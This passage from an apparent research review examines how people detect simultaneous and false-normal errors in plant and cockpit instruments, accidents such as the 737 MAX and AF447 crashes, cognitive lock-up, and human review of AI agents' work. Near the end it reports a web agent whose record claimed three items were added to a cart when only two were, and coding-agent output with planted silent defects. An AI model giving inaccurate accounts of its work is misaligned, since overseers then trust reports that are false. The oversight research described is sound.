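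A second search has worked best in the laboratory. In another experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, researchers ended each search once people found the first target, then showed the same display again a few displays later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone. In the plant, the nearest equivalent would be to label gauge A as faulty, cover it and later check the others again from the start. But covering A could also hide a clue to a shared fault, so the operator would need to record what was wrong with it.

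How much a second search helps depends on why people missed the error the first time. If someone misses 30% of errors on each look and the misses are random, they will still have missed 9% after two looks. If half of the errors missed on the first look are ones the person can never see, they will still have missed about 18%.

Some misses are random, while others recur on the same target. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites earlier work in which people searching for a clearly visible T missed it largely at random, so missing it once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026), 22 people searched every display twice. On displays with one bold T and one faint T, they missed a target both times in 17.8% of cases, compared with about 11% expected by chance.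 Most of the excess came from missing the same target again, especially the faint one. A second reviewer might find that target just as hard to see, so adding people would not necessarily solve the problem.

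## Can trained crews tell when several instruments falsely read normal?

Trained crews often notice a false-normal reading when a source unaffected by the fault, such as a chart or runway lights, contradicts it, but they may notice late. Experimenters have mostly falsified one system at a time. In one control-room experiment, several indicators were false at once, but only one crew took part, so it can't show how often crews catch such errors.

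### Why nothing prompts a check

Operators can't check every instrument all the time, so they depend on alarms and odd readings to direct their attention. An instrument that falsely reads normal shows nothing odd, and any alarm that takes its signal from that instrument stays silent.

According to *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), the computer worm Stuxnet took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010 and made the control-room displays mimic normal operation. Comparing the displays would not have helped an operator detect the attack, because displays that all mimic normal operation agree with each other.

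A badly designed indicator can have the same effect without an attacker. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The light depended on the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's position. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, a clue that the valve was still open, but the operators attributed the heat to a leak they already knew about.

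Two wrong sensors can also cause an automated system to reject a correct one. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a test flight crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. French investigators found that water had frozen inside two of the three sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and both had stuck at nearly the same value. The third still worked, but the aircraft's computers rejected its reading because the other two agreed. The automatic protection against flying too slowly then did not act when the pilots slowed down to test it.

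In each case, people needed evidence that did not pass through the faulty part of the system. Adams and colleagues point out that reactor operators usually have such evidence, because they can compare digital displays with older analog ones and with local displays out in the plant. Experiments can test whether operators use this evidence and whether they work out which source is right.

### One reactor crew with false displays

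Adams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, recruited two licensed operators to run a full-scale simulation of a reactor control room. One acted as supervisor, choosing procedures and reading out the steps, and the other checked the panels and worked the controls. The two had 60 years of experience between them, according to *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019), a slide presentation on the experiment.

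The experiment used two faults that each drain the water that cools the reactor core. In one, two valves that are normally closed open over 20 seconds and lock, letting water flow at full pressure into a system not built for that pressure. In the other, a relief valve sticks fully open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each fault once with true indications and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. The rest of the ten runs used unrelated malfunctions so that the operators would not learn what to expect.

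The core had enough cooling in every run, but this doesn't show that the operators recognized the false indicators. The plant's automatic safety systems also acted, in some cases before the operators did, so some runs might have ended with a safe core even if the operators had noticed nothing.

The false indicators also made no statistically significant difference to the operators' ratings of their workload or their own performance. With the two open valves, the operators rated the version with true indications as more demanding. Adams and colleagues think this is because that version was the first scenario, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels.

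The operators did notice that something was wrong. They discussed each run afterward, before they knew the purpose of the experiment. In a few of these discussions, they mentioned that the indicators looked odd, and once they joked that it might be a cyber-attack. When the researchers explained the experiment, the operators said that they had wondered about false displays during some runs and that one run had reminded them of Three Mile Island.

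The crews did not try to work out which indicators were false, however, because they didn't regard that as their job. They said a crew follows procedures until the plant is stable, and an incident team diagnoses the fault afterwards. In most laboratory studies of automation errors, the participants' whole task is to identify the error. A reactor crew that notices an odd reading, leaves it unexplained and keeps the core cool has done what its employer wants. A researcher who counts only identified errors would still score this as a miss.

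Following procedures can protect a crew from a false indicator, because the right steps may work whichever gauge is wrong. But the supervisor uses alarms and readings to choose the procedure. If enough of them are false, the crew may correctly carry out the wrong procedure. Adams proposes studying this next by trying to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure.

### Why the pilot study gives no detection rate

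*Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) describes a Sandia project meant to learn whether operators recognise false indications and whether they then keep the plant safe. Results from one crew can't settle either question for crews in general. Even if these operators had noticed the false indicators in all four false-normal runs, the 95% interval around their detection rate would run from 40% to 100%. That interval assumes the four runs are independent. If the crew would either always or never notice false indicators, the four runs amount to one observation, and the interval widens to about 3% to 100%.

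The order of the runs causes a separate problem. The researchers put both true versions on the first day so that suspicion of the displays would not affect those runs. But the operators spent that day trying to diagnose the faults, then decided that this was unrealistic and simply followed the procedures. A difference between the true and false runs could therefore come from the indicators, from practice or from the new approach. These effects could also cancel out, which might be why the ratings barely differed.

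The setting made detection harder because the operators lacked what may be the best check on a false display, a colleague out in the plant who could report what was happening there. They said that a crew normally has about five people, and they suggested that an experimenter play this colleague. The setting may also have made detection easier. The researchers recommend rewording their recruitment materials so that future participants don't guess the purpose, which suggests that these operators may have been more suspicious than usual.

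The experiment still comes closest to addressing simultaneous errors, because several indicators were false for the same reason. Adams and colleagues do not state how many indicators were false in each run, and they did not compare runs with fewer and more false indicators.

### When the view outside contradicts the instrument

Larger groups of pilots have taken part in similar experiments, though with fewer false indications. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues had 30 Airbus pilots fly a simulator in which an attacker interfered with one system per flight. The pilots flew one at a time, with an experimenter acting as co-pilot in a limited role.

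One of the attacks made an instrument falsely read normal. Pilots descending to a runway follow the *glideslope*, a radio beam that shows whether they are too high or too low. The simulated attacker transmitted a false beam that led to the far end of the runway. A pilot who followed it saw a normal indication and heard no alarm while flying about 350 feet too high, and risked running out of runway after landing.

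The pilots noticed this only when they were close to the ground. Twenty-six of the 30 broke off their first approach, at an average height of 930 feet. At a typical rate of descent, that is about 80 seconds before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected their path and landed. The researchers had expected pilots to notice at around 1,000 feet, when they came out of the cloud and could see a row of lights beside the runway that changes colour with the angle of approach. The average height fits that explanation well. In thicker cloud, the pilots might have noticed much later.

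Some pilots noticed a problem but couldn't locate it. The glideslope is one half of a landing system, and the other half, which keeps the aircraft in line with the runway, was still correct. After breaking off the approach, eight pilots kept using the correct half. Eleven abandoned the whole landing system for satellite navigation or guidance from controllers because they couldn't tell which part was at fault. The remaining seven used another radio beacon or landed by eye. Abandoning the whole system resembles the system-wide distrust in the gauge experiments, but here it caused little difficulty and was probably wise, since the pilots had good alternatives.

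In the other two attacks, the wrong indication was a false alarm. A false warning that the ground was dangerously close made 20 of the 30 pilots abort their first landing. They began to climb at an average height of 404 feet. The standard deviation was 51 feet, compared with 236 feet for the false glideslope. An alarm prompts a practised response at a predictable moment, but pilots have to notice a false-normal reading themselves, and some take much longer than others.

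Many pilots dealt with repeated false alarms by switching the system off or limiting what it did. Twelve switched off the ground warning. In the third attack, which simulated other aircraft on a collision course, 11 switched off the collision warning, and another 15 left it in a mode that reports nearby aircraft but gives no instructions to avoid them. Switching a system off stops its false alarms, but also its warnings of real danger. Pilots who kept the reporting mode could still get false reports of nearby aircraft.

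Crews would probably do worse in service, because the pilots in this study knew it was about cyber-attacks, although they didn't know which system would fail or when.

### When a chart is the only check

*What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (Buch, Geister and colleagues, 2019) describes simulator trials for the European Aviation Safety Agency in which a single flight could include several attacks. The researchers misled the airline pilots about the trials' purpose, so the pilots were less prepared than those in Smith and colleagues' study.

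On six of the seven flights, the researchers had lowered the runway height stored in the flight computer's landing database from 169 feet above sea level to zero, so that the computed path would reach the ground about half a nautical mile too soon. Cloud hid the runway until the aircraft was about 300 feet up. Any display that took its path from the database would have shown the aircraft where it should be, so this one false number could produce several consistent errors.

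On five of the six flights, the pilot compared the aircraft's altitude with the printed approach chart and found the discrepancy. On the sixth, the pilot skipped that check, and the crew followed the false path down to the lowest permitted altitude. They climbed away only because they could not see the runway. With so few flights, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, but the chart check clearly explains the difference. The chart was correct because it did not depend on the database, and checking against it was already part of the pilots' routine.

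The same pilots did much worse with a false *load sheet*, the document that gives an aircraft's weight and how it is distributed. The total weight was right, but the distribution was wrong and led to a dangerous take-off setting. Pilots accepted the document on six of the seven flights. They had no equally simple way of checking it, and load sheets often change before a flight. Some said they would have looked into such a large change on a real flight, so the simulator may have made them less careful.

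A pilot can be good at catching one instrument that falsely reads normal and poor at catching another on the same flight. Whether the pilot has a usable cross-check for each instrument explains this difference better than the pilot's general vigilance does.

### Does a warning help?

If people miss false-normal readings because nothing prompts a check, a warning should help. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* with 22 pilots, later excluding one. The pilots flew by hand towards an airport and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon.

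For half of the pilots, the needle that points to the beacon swung round 8 nautical miles too early, while the others had a correct needle. The needle normally swings round when the aircraft passes over the beacon, so only the timing was wrong. A pilot who believed the false reading would think he had missed his turn. Every pilot flew the approach once with no warning and once after an air traffic controller had warned of a possible cyber-attack on the aircraft. The table shows how many turned in the right place.

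| | False needle | Correct needle |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| Warning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

Without a warning, six of the ten pilots with a false needle turned too soon, even though they could have checked their position against other beacons or descended below the cloud to look. With a warning, three more of these pilots turned correctly, but three pilots whose instruments were working turned incorrectly, so 15 of 21 turns were correct with or without the warning. The warning had no statistically significant effect in either group.

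The warning seems to have made pilots doubt their instruments without helping them tell which readings were wrong. In signal detection terms, this would be a lower criterion without better sensitivity. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers recorded where pilots turned, not whether they thought an instrument was wrong. A pilot could also turn too soon because it was hard to fly by hand while checking everything else.

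The warning was also vague and came with a ban on further radio contact, so pilots couldn't ask the controller for their position. Pilots said afterwards they wanted to know which parts of the aircraft the attack had affected. A warning that named the beacon would probably have done more good and less harm, but the experiment did not include one.

By chance, the pilots in the group with the false needle were much more experienced, averaging 6,063 flight hours against 951 in the other group. They still did worse when there was no warning. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain their errors, though being out of practice at flying by hand might.

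### Looking at a false reading

Gontar and colleagues also tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds from the moment the false needle moved. Without a warning, pilots with the false needle spent 47% of their looking time on the navigation instruments, compared with 27% for pilots with a correct one, and 35% on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60%. Most of them turned in the wrong place even though they were looking in the right area. They also looked less at instruments they would have needed to notice a second error, although the experiment didn't include one to test this.

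The reactor operators looked near the false displays too, according to Adams. In neither study was simply overlooking the instruments the main difficulty.

Brams, Hooge and colleagues (2018), in *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, give a better idea of what happens between looking at an instrument and noticing a fault. In their study, 24 airline pilots and 26 people with no flying experience watched 16 half-minute videos of a cockpit during turns, climbs and descents. One of six instruments froze during 12 of the videos, and all six worked in the other four. Participants knew they were looking for a fault and clicked on any instrument they thought had failed.

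| | Pilots | Non-pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 48% |
| Time from failure to first look at the instrument | 2.7 s | 3.8 s |
| Time from failure to correct click | 9.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Average length of a look | 0.51 s | 0.68 s |
| Shifts between areas per video | 34.5 | 27.5 |

The accuracy figures include videos in which participants correctly answered that nothing was wrong, so they are not detection rates. Pilots' accuracy on the 12 faulty videos could have been anywhere from about 52%, if they were right about all four fault-free videos, to about 86%, if they were wrong about all four. Even at the upper figure, pilots who were actively searching for a single fault among six instruments got about one in seven faulty videos wrong.

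On average, pilots looked at the frozen instrument within three seconds but took almost seven seconds more to click on it. The comparison is rough because the three-second figure can include videos in which they never found the fault. The delay makes sense because an altimeter that freezes at 2,000 feet is correct at that moment and becomes wrong only as the aircraft climbs. To notice, a pilot has to remember the earlier reading and expect a change, or see that another instrument shows a climb.

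Pilots moved their eyes between instruments more often than non-pilots did, but the eight most successful pilots made fewer separate looks than the eight least successful, so looking around more was not enough by itself. The more successful pilots may have had a better idea of what each instrument should show next, and so learned more from each look. Eight people in each group is too few to be sure.

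Experience other than flying may also help. Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found that video gamers generally controlled simulated drones about as well as aviators did, and that people who did not play games did worse than both. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber-attacks.

### Adding a second false instrument

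Participants in Brams and colleagues' study could use five working instruments to judge the sixth. A single fault that affects several instruments can remove the most important comparison. Many aircraft sense outside air pressure through a small opening called a static port. If it becomes blocked, the altimeter freezes and the vertical speed indicator reads zero. The two readings agree and indicate level flight, while the aircraft may be descending. The pilot has to notice that they disagree with something else, such as the engine power, the view outside or a satellite altitude.

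Adams and colleagues and Gontar and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the number of false instruments. Gontar and colleagues began with one fairly easy false reading, which they expected about half of the pilots to handle, because they feared that a very complex attack would defeat too many pilots for the results to reveal much. For example, if no pilot can cope with three false instruments, researchers can't find out whether four are harder.

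Such an experiment would also have to control which sources stay correct. If pilots with a false altimeter and a false vertical speed indicator did worse than pilots with only a false altimeter, the reason could be that two errors are harder to handle than one, or that the first group had lost its best cross-check. To separate these explanations, a third group could have a false altimeter and an equally obvious error in an unrelated instrument, such as the compass. If only the pilots with the false vertical speed indicator did worse, the lost cross-check would be the more likely explanation. If both groups with two errors did equally badly, the number of errors would matter more.

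## What do many alerts and contradictory readings at once do to a crew?

A crew in a cockpit or control room is more likely to notice a problem when many alerts go off at once than when a reading is falsely normal, which gives them no reason to look. But many alerts can make it harder to work out what has failed and what to do about it, because some may be false or contradict each other.

### More alerts, slower answers

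*Detection* means noticing that something is wrong, *diagnosis* means working out which fault is behind it, and *response* means choosing and carrying out the right action. Suppose that the operator of the hypothetical plant is busy and has a 60% chance of noticing any one alarm within a minute. If a fault sets off five alarms and she notices each one independently, her chance of noticing at least one is

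1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99,

or 99%. But if each alarm has its own two-minute checklist and only one checklist deals with the real fault, she will need six minutes on average to get through the right one, working in random order. With a single correct alarm she would have needed two. If none of the five alarms leads to the right checklist, she could finish them all and still not know what has failed.

The evidence comes from accidents and related experiments. In the accidents, several indications were wrong at once, but there is no matching flight with fewer alerts for comparison. The experiments include comparisons, but most of their alerts were true.

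### One sensor and two 737 MAX accidents

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it examined what Boeing had expected pilots to do.

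The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and on both flights the left one read far too high. A function called MCAS used these sensors. When either one showed a high angle, with the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. One faulty sensor therefore confronted the crews with several things at once:

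| What the crew saw or felt | Was it correct? |
|---|---|
| The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall | No, the warning came from the faulty sensor |
| Airspeed and altitude were lower on the left displays than on the right | The left readings were wrong |
| Alerts reported that the airspeeds and the altitudes disagreed | Yes, but they didn't show which side was wrong |
| The stabiliser pushed the nose down | The movement was real, but its cause was a wrong reading |

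Three crews faced this fault, because the Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. The crew on that flight countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the stabiliser was moving automatically. The captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return almost immediately, then switched it off and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely.

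The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, though they only partly countered the last few. They also asked a controller to confirm their altitude and later their speed. That was a sensible cross-check, but the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so it may have been wrong too.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

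All three crews detected a problem, but only the first both diagnosed it and kept control. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches within minutes of take-off, so their difficulty was at least partly in responding to the problem.

### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),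 the US regulator.

To check the hazard, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Because the test didn't simulate a faulty sensor, the column didn't shake and the pilots got no alerts about disagreeing airspeeds or altitudes.

The tests could therefore show only how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else is wrong. On the real flights, the control column began to shake around take-off, before the flaps were up and MCAS could act, so the crews were already dealing with other symptoms when the most dangerous one, the moving stabiliser, appeared. Boeing had also concluded that pilots would recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but the movements on these flights stopped and started, which may have made them harder to recognise.

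The NTSB concludes that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts on pilots, but its evidence can't show how large that effect was. No one tested comparable crews on the stabiliser movement both with and without the other alerts, and the earlier Lion Air crew coped despite those alerts. The NTSB (2019) also stresses in its announcement that the report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

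### What the NTSB asked for, and what changed

The report makes seven recommendations to the FAA. Two are to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they predict how pilots will respond, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed. One applies to the 737 MAX, the other to the rest of the US-certified airliners. A third is to notify foreign regulators. Two more are for tested methods of checking manufacturers' predictions and for rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods. A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The last two recommendations concern diagnostic tools that show crews which failure matters most.

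The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to stay off if they disagree and to act only once each time the angle becomes high. The FAA also required a working alert for when the sensors disagree. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner designs certified after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted two new versions of the 737 MAX from this requirement. In return, it required the MAX fleet to get an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning. These measures address the faulty sensor and the alerting system, but they don't provide a tested method for predicting what pilots will do.

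### When every airspeed reading becomes unreliable

The 737 MAX crews still had correct readings on one side. In June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost reliable airspeed readings on all their displays. Ice had blocked the *pitot probes*, small tubes that sense airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died when it hit the Atlantic.

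According to the NTSB's summary, the official French report found that failure messages appeared one after another without helping the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or connect the messages with the right procedure. When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots can fly safely by holding a known nose angle and engine power, without working out which reading is correct. But they first need to recognise the problem, and none of the messages indicated that airspeed was unreliable.

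The stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could bring the warning back. An alert can therefore be inconsistent over time as well as conflict with other indications.

The French investigators recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases. The recommendation closed in February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

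### A failed computer that hides a leak

A true alert can also mislead a crew if it plausibly explains the signs of a different fault. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures in Highly Automated Fourth Generation Aircraft*, tested this with 20 active A330 pilots, who flew in pairs in a simulator. The simulation began about two-thirds of the way through the cruise on an Atlantic crossing and included a fuel leak of 1.5 kg a second. The pilots had been briefed that one of the two fuel computers was out of service, and during the flight they lost automatic fuel management altogether, so a computer fault could seem to explain any odd fuel reading.

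Some crews blamed the computers and tried several resets, and some settled on a wrong diagnosis. Others expected the checklists to resolve the problem, but following the checklists reconfigured the fuel system, which made the leak harder to understand. Crews did better when they knew how the system worked and compared its behaviour with other sources of information.

The best crew lost 41% of the fuel that could leak out and the worst lost 94%. Mohrmann and colleagues projected each flight to its chosen airport and found that the best crew would have landed with about 4,470 kg of fuel, while the worst would have run out before landing. No crew had a leak without the computer failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder the failure made the diagnosis. The links between particular habits and fuel loss are also tentative, because the researchers inferred them from the rankings of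 only ten crews.

### Staying with the first fault

Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to stay with a first fault and neglect later ones. It differs from a subsequent search miss because the person may know about the second fault and still not deal with it. The best-known example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which crashed in 1972 while its crew worked on a landing-gear problem and missed warnings that the aircraft was losing height.

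*Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes a 1989 experiment in which Moray and Rotenberg demonstrated the effect. Participants supervised a simulated heating and cooling system with four subsystems. In one scenario, a single subsystem failed. In another, a second failed before participants could have dealt with the first. They took much longer to turn to the second fault than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg attributed this to people's limited capacity to process information.

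Later experiments suggest that limited capacity isn't the whole explanation. In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making in a supervisory control task* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), people supervised four systems on a ship. They could stabilise a newly failed system to gain time, but most didn't, and handled the faults one after another. They also neglected monitoring while diagnosing a fault. In experiments by Meij in 2004, people fought simulated fires on a ship. They noticed the second fire but didn't respond to it until they had put out the first, and making the first fire harder to diagnose did not increase this tendency.

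In *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, Schreuder and Mioch (2011) used the same kind of task to test whether people stay with a fault because they have nearly finished dealing with it. Forty-six people asked up to four questions about each fire to find out how to put it out. An urgent fire appeared after they had asked either one or three questions about the first. They earned one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number if they failed to put it out.

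| When the urgent fire appeared | Finished the first fire anyway | Average time to switch |
|---|---|---|
| After one question | 11% | 4.1 s |
| After three questions | 43% | 5.9 s |

Anyone who finished putting out the first fire always lost the urgent one and scored 1 − 3 = −2. Someone who switched immediately could score 3 − 1 = 2 even after losing the first fire. Time pressure made no difference, although it was a cause of lock-up in an earlier model by Mioch and colleagues.

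Some of these decisions may have been reasonable gambles, because participants could see how long they had for the first fire but not for the urgent one. With one question left, they might have hoped to save both. Lock-up fell with practice, from 34% the first time people faced each situation to 21% the second, but the effect of having nearly finished persisted. A similar pull to finish may affect pilots who continue a badly set-up landing when they should climb away, a problem Singh (2025) reviews in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*.

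In the largest of these experiments, *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016), 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions. Only some of them faced a second failure, and they reacted to it more slowly than to the first. People with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both failures, and their advantage was larger for the second.

According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* (2016), the participants were students, the displays resembled those of an Airbus A320, and the autopilot failed first, then an engine. If the failures always came in that order, some of the delay in reacting to the engine failure could be because it was harder to notice. A fairer comparison would measure how quickly people react to the same engine failure when it happens alone.

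Some of these experiments vary the number of faults, which makes them more direct evidence than most, but they study faults that the displays report correctly. Someone fixated on a first fault would presumably be even slower to notice a reading that is falsely normal, since nothing would interrupt them, but none of these experiments tests that.

### The cost of alarms that lead nowhere

A false alarm also takes up the time of the person who has to rule it out. In the first experiment of Kerstholt and Passenier's *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of them false alarms, on a simulated ship. False alarms changed how often the students looked at each system and increased the time they took to solve problems. The students also tended to deal with disturbances one at a time, which slowed them when one fault spread to other systems.

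Together, these two tendencies can cause an operator to reach a real alarm too late. Suppose a tank overflows six minutes after its alarm sounds, and three false alarms came just before it, each of which takes two minutes to rule out. An operator who handles the alarms in order reaches the real one just as the tank overflows. If she first spends 20 seconds judging how urgent each alarm is, she will have looked at all four in 80 seconds.

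True but irrelevant alerts also take up a crew's time. On the 737 MAX, the altitude readings did disagree, but a crew that worked through the altitude checklist first had less time to stop the stabiliser.

### Grouping alerts by their likely cause

Designers can reduce the burden of many simultaneous alerts with displays that group alerts under a likely cause or show the most urgent action first. In 2000, Singer and Dekker published an experiment on how pilots perform with different warning systems when several things fail.

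Experiments of this kind need many trials. If pilots made no identification errors in 30 independent approaches with a new display, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. Researchers also need to include cases where the display shows the wrong cause, because even a display that helps pilots when it is right may mislead them in those cases.

How reliable the grouping has to be depends on what people would do without it. Suppose that an operator finds the real cause in time in 70% of cases when she sees a plain list of alarms. With a grouped display, she finds it in 95% of cases if the grouping is right but only 20% if it is wrong, because she follows the wrong explanation. If *p* is the chance that the grouping is right, the grouped display is better when

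0.95p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.7,

which means that *p* must exceed two-thirds. It has to be higher still if a wrong diagnosis does more damage than a slow one.

Grouping alerts by cause is most likely to be right when engineers know the possible causes in advance and each leaves a distinct pattern. If a failed power supply always cuts the signal from the same eight tank gauges, one message about the supply is more useful than eight about the tanks. The system should also measure the supply itself, because the gauges could lose signal for another reason.

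Grouping alerts can fail when two faults occur together. Software that looks for one cause to explain every symptom might have attributed the A330's leak to the failed fuel computers, as some crews did. Grouping can also fail when its logic depends on the faulty sensors. With two angle-of-attack sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree, but it needs other evidence to identify which is wrong. The left sensor on the Ethiopian flight read 74.5 degrees, which is so implausible for an airliner just after take-off that software could have identified it as faulty. The 20-degree difference on the Lion Air flights would have been harder to resolve. A third sensor usually helps, but not when two fail in the same way, as they did near Perpignan.

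Jipp suggests that automation could rank failures for operators. A ranking saves time, but it may discourage people from checking the diagnosis behind it. In a second experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two support tools that offered the same advice. One tool presented the correct action directly, while the other first required students to enter the symptoms. Students with the direct tool took more wrong actions.

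A grouped alarm in the plant could use the same approach. It could show the power supply as the likely cause and prompt the operator to enter the supply's voltage before it hides the eight tank alarms. If the voltage is normal, the tank alarms should stay on the screen.

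## How well do people find errors in sets of AI outputs?

In recent experiments, people checking the work of AI *agents* (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) caught roughly 40% to 55% of the errors. These experiments are small, and most score one known error or one verdict per output, so they are mostly indirect evidence of how well people find errors that occur together.

### One answer, several unstated assumptions

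Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It records its steps in writing and screenshots, and the user can edit its plan or take over the browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out runs that hit technical problems or timed out.

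| Task | Completed runs | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they aren't detection rates. They don't show how many errors the agent made or how many the participants caught and fixed.

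In the one failed pizza run, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's record listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two. The record was a false-normal reading, and the participant believed it and didn't use the cart to check it.

The aquarium task comes closer to simultaneous errors, because one total could rest on several doubtful assumptions. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants in those runs noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also changed from day to day. Three participants noticed this and wanted to handle it in different ways, such as using the average or the highest price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because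 the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

A participant who corrected the child's price could still have had a wrong total because of the other assumptions, and nothing about the total would have shown it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored the results generously, counting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. They didn't vary the number of assumptions or compare running three tasks at once with running one.

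### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each used the agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a *silent defect*, which the tests didn't detect, in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

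They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Where the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
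| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

In most of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants in the life-support simulation could get the necessary readings with a click, but a code reviewer has to think of the right test first, so skill probably matters more in code review. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

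Participants usually didn't know when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high as when they had fixed one. Time was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent on repairs, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

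Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks dealt with the right requirement and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant said afterwards that the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so 28% may be closer to what they would achieve on similar defects.

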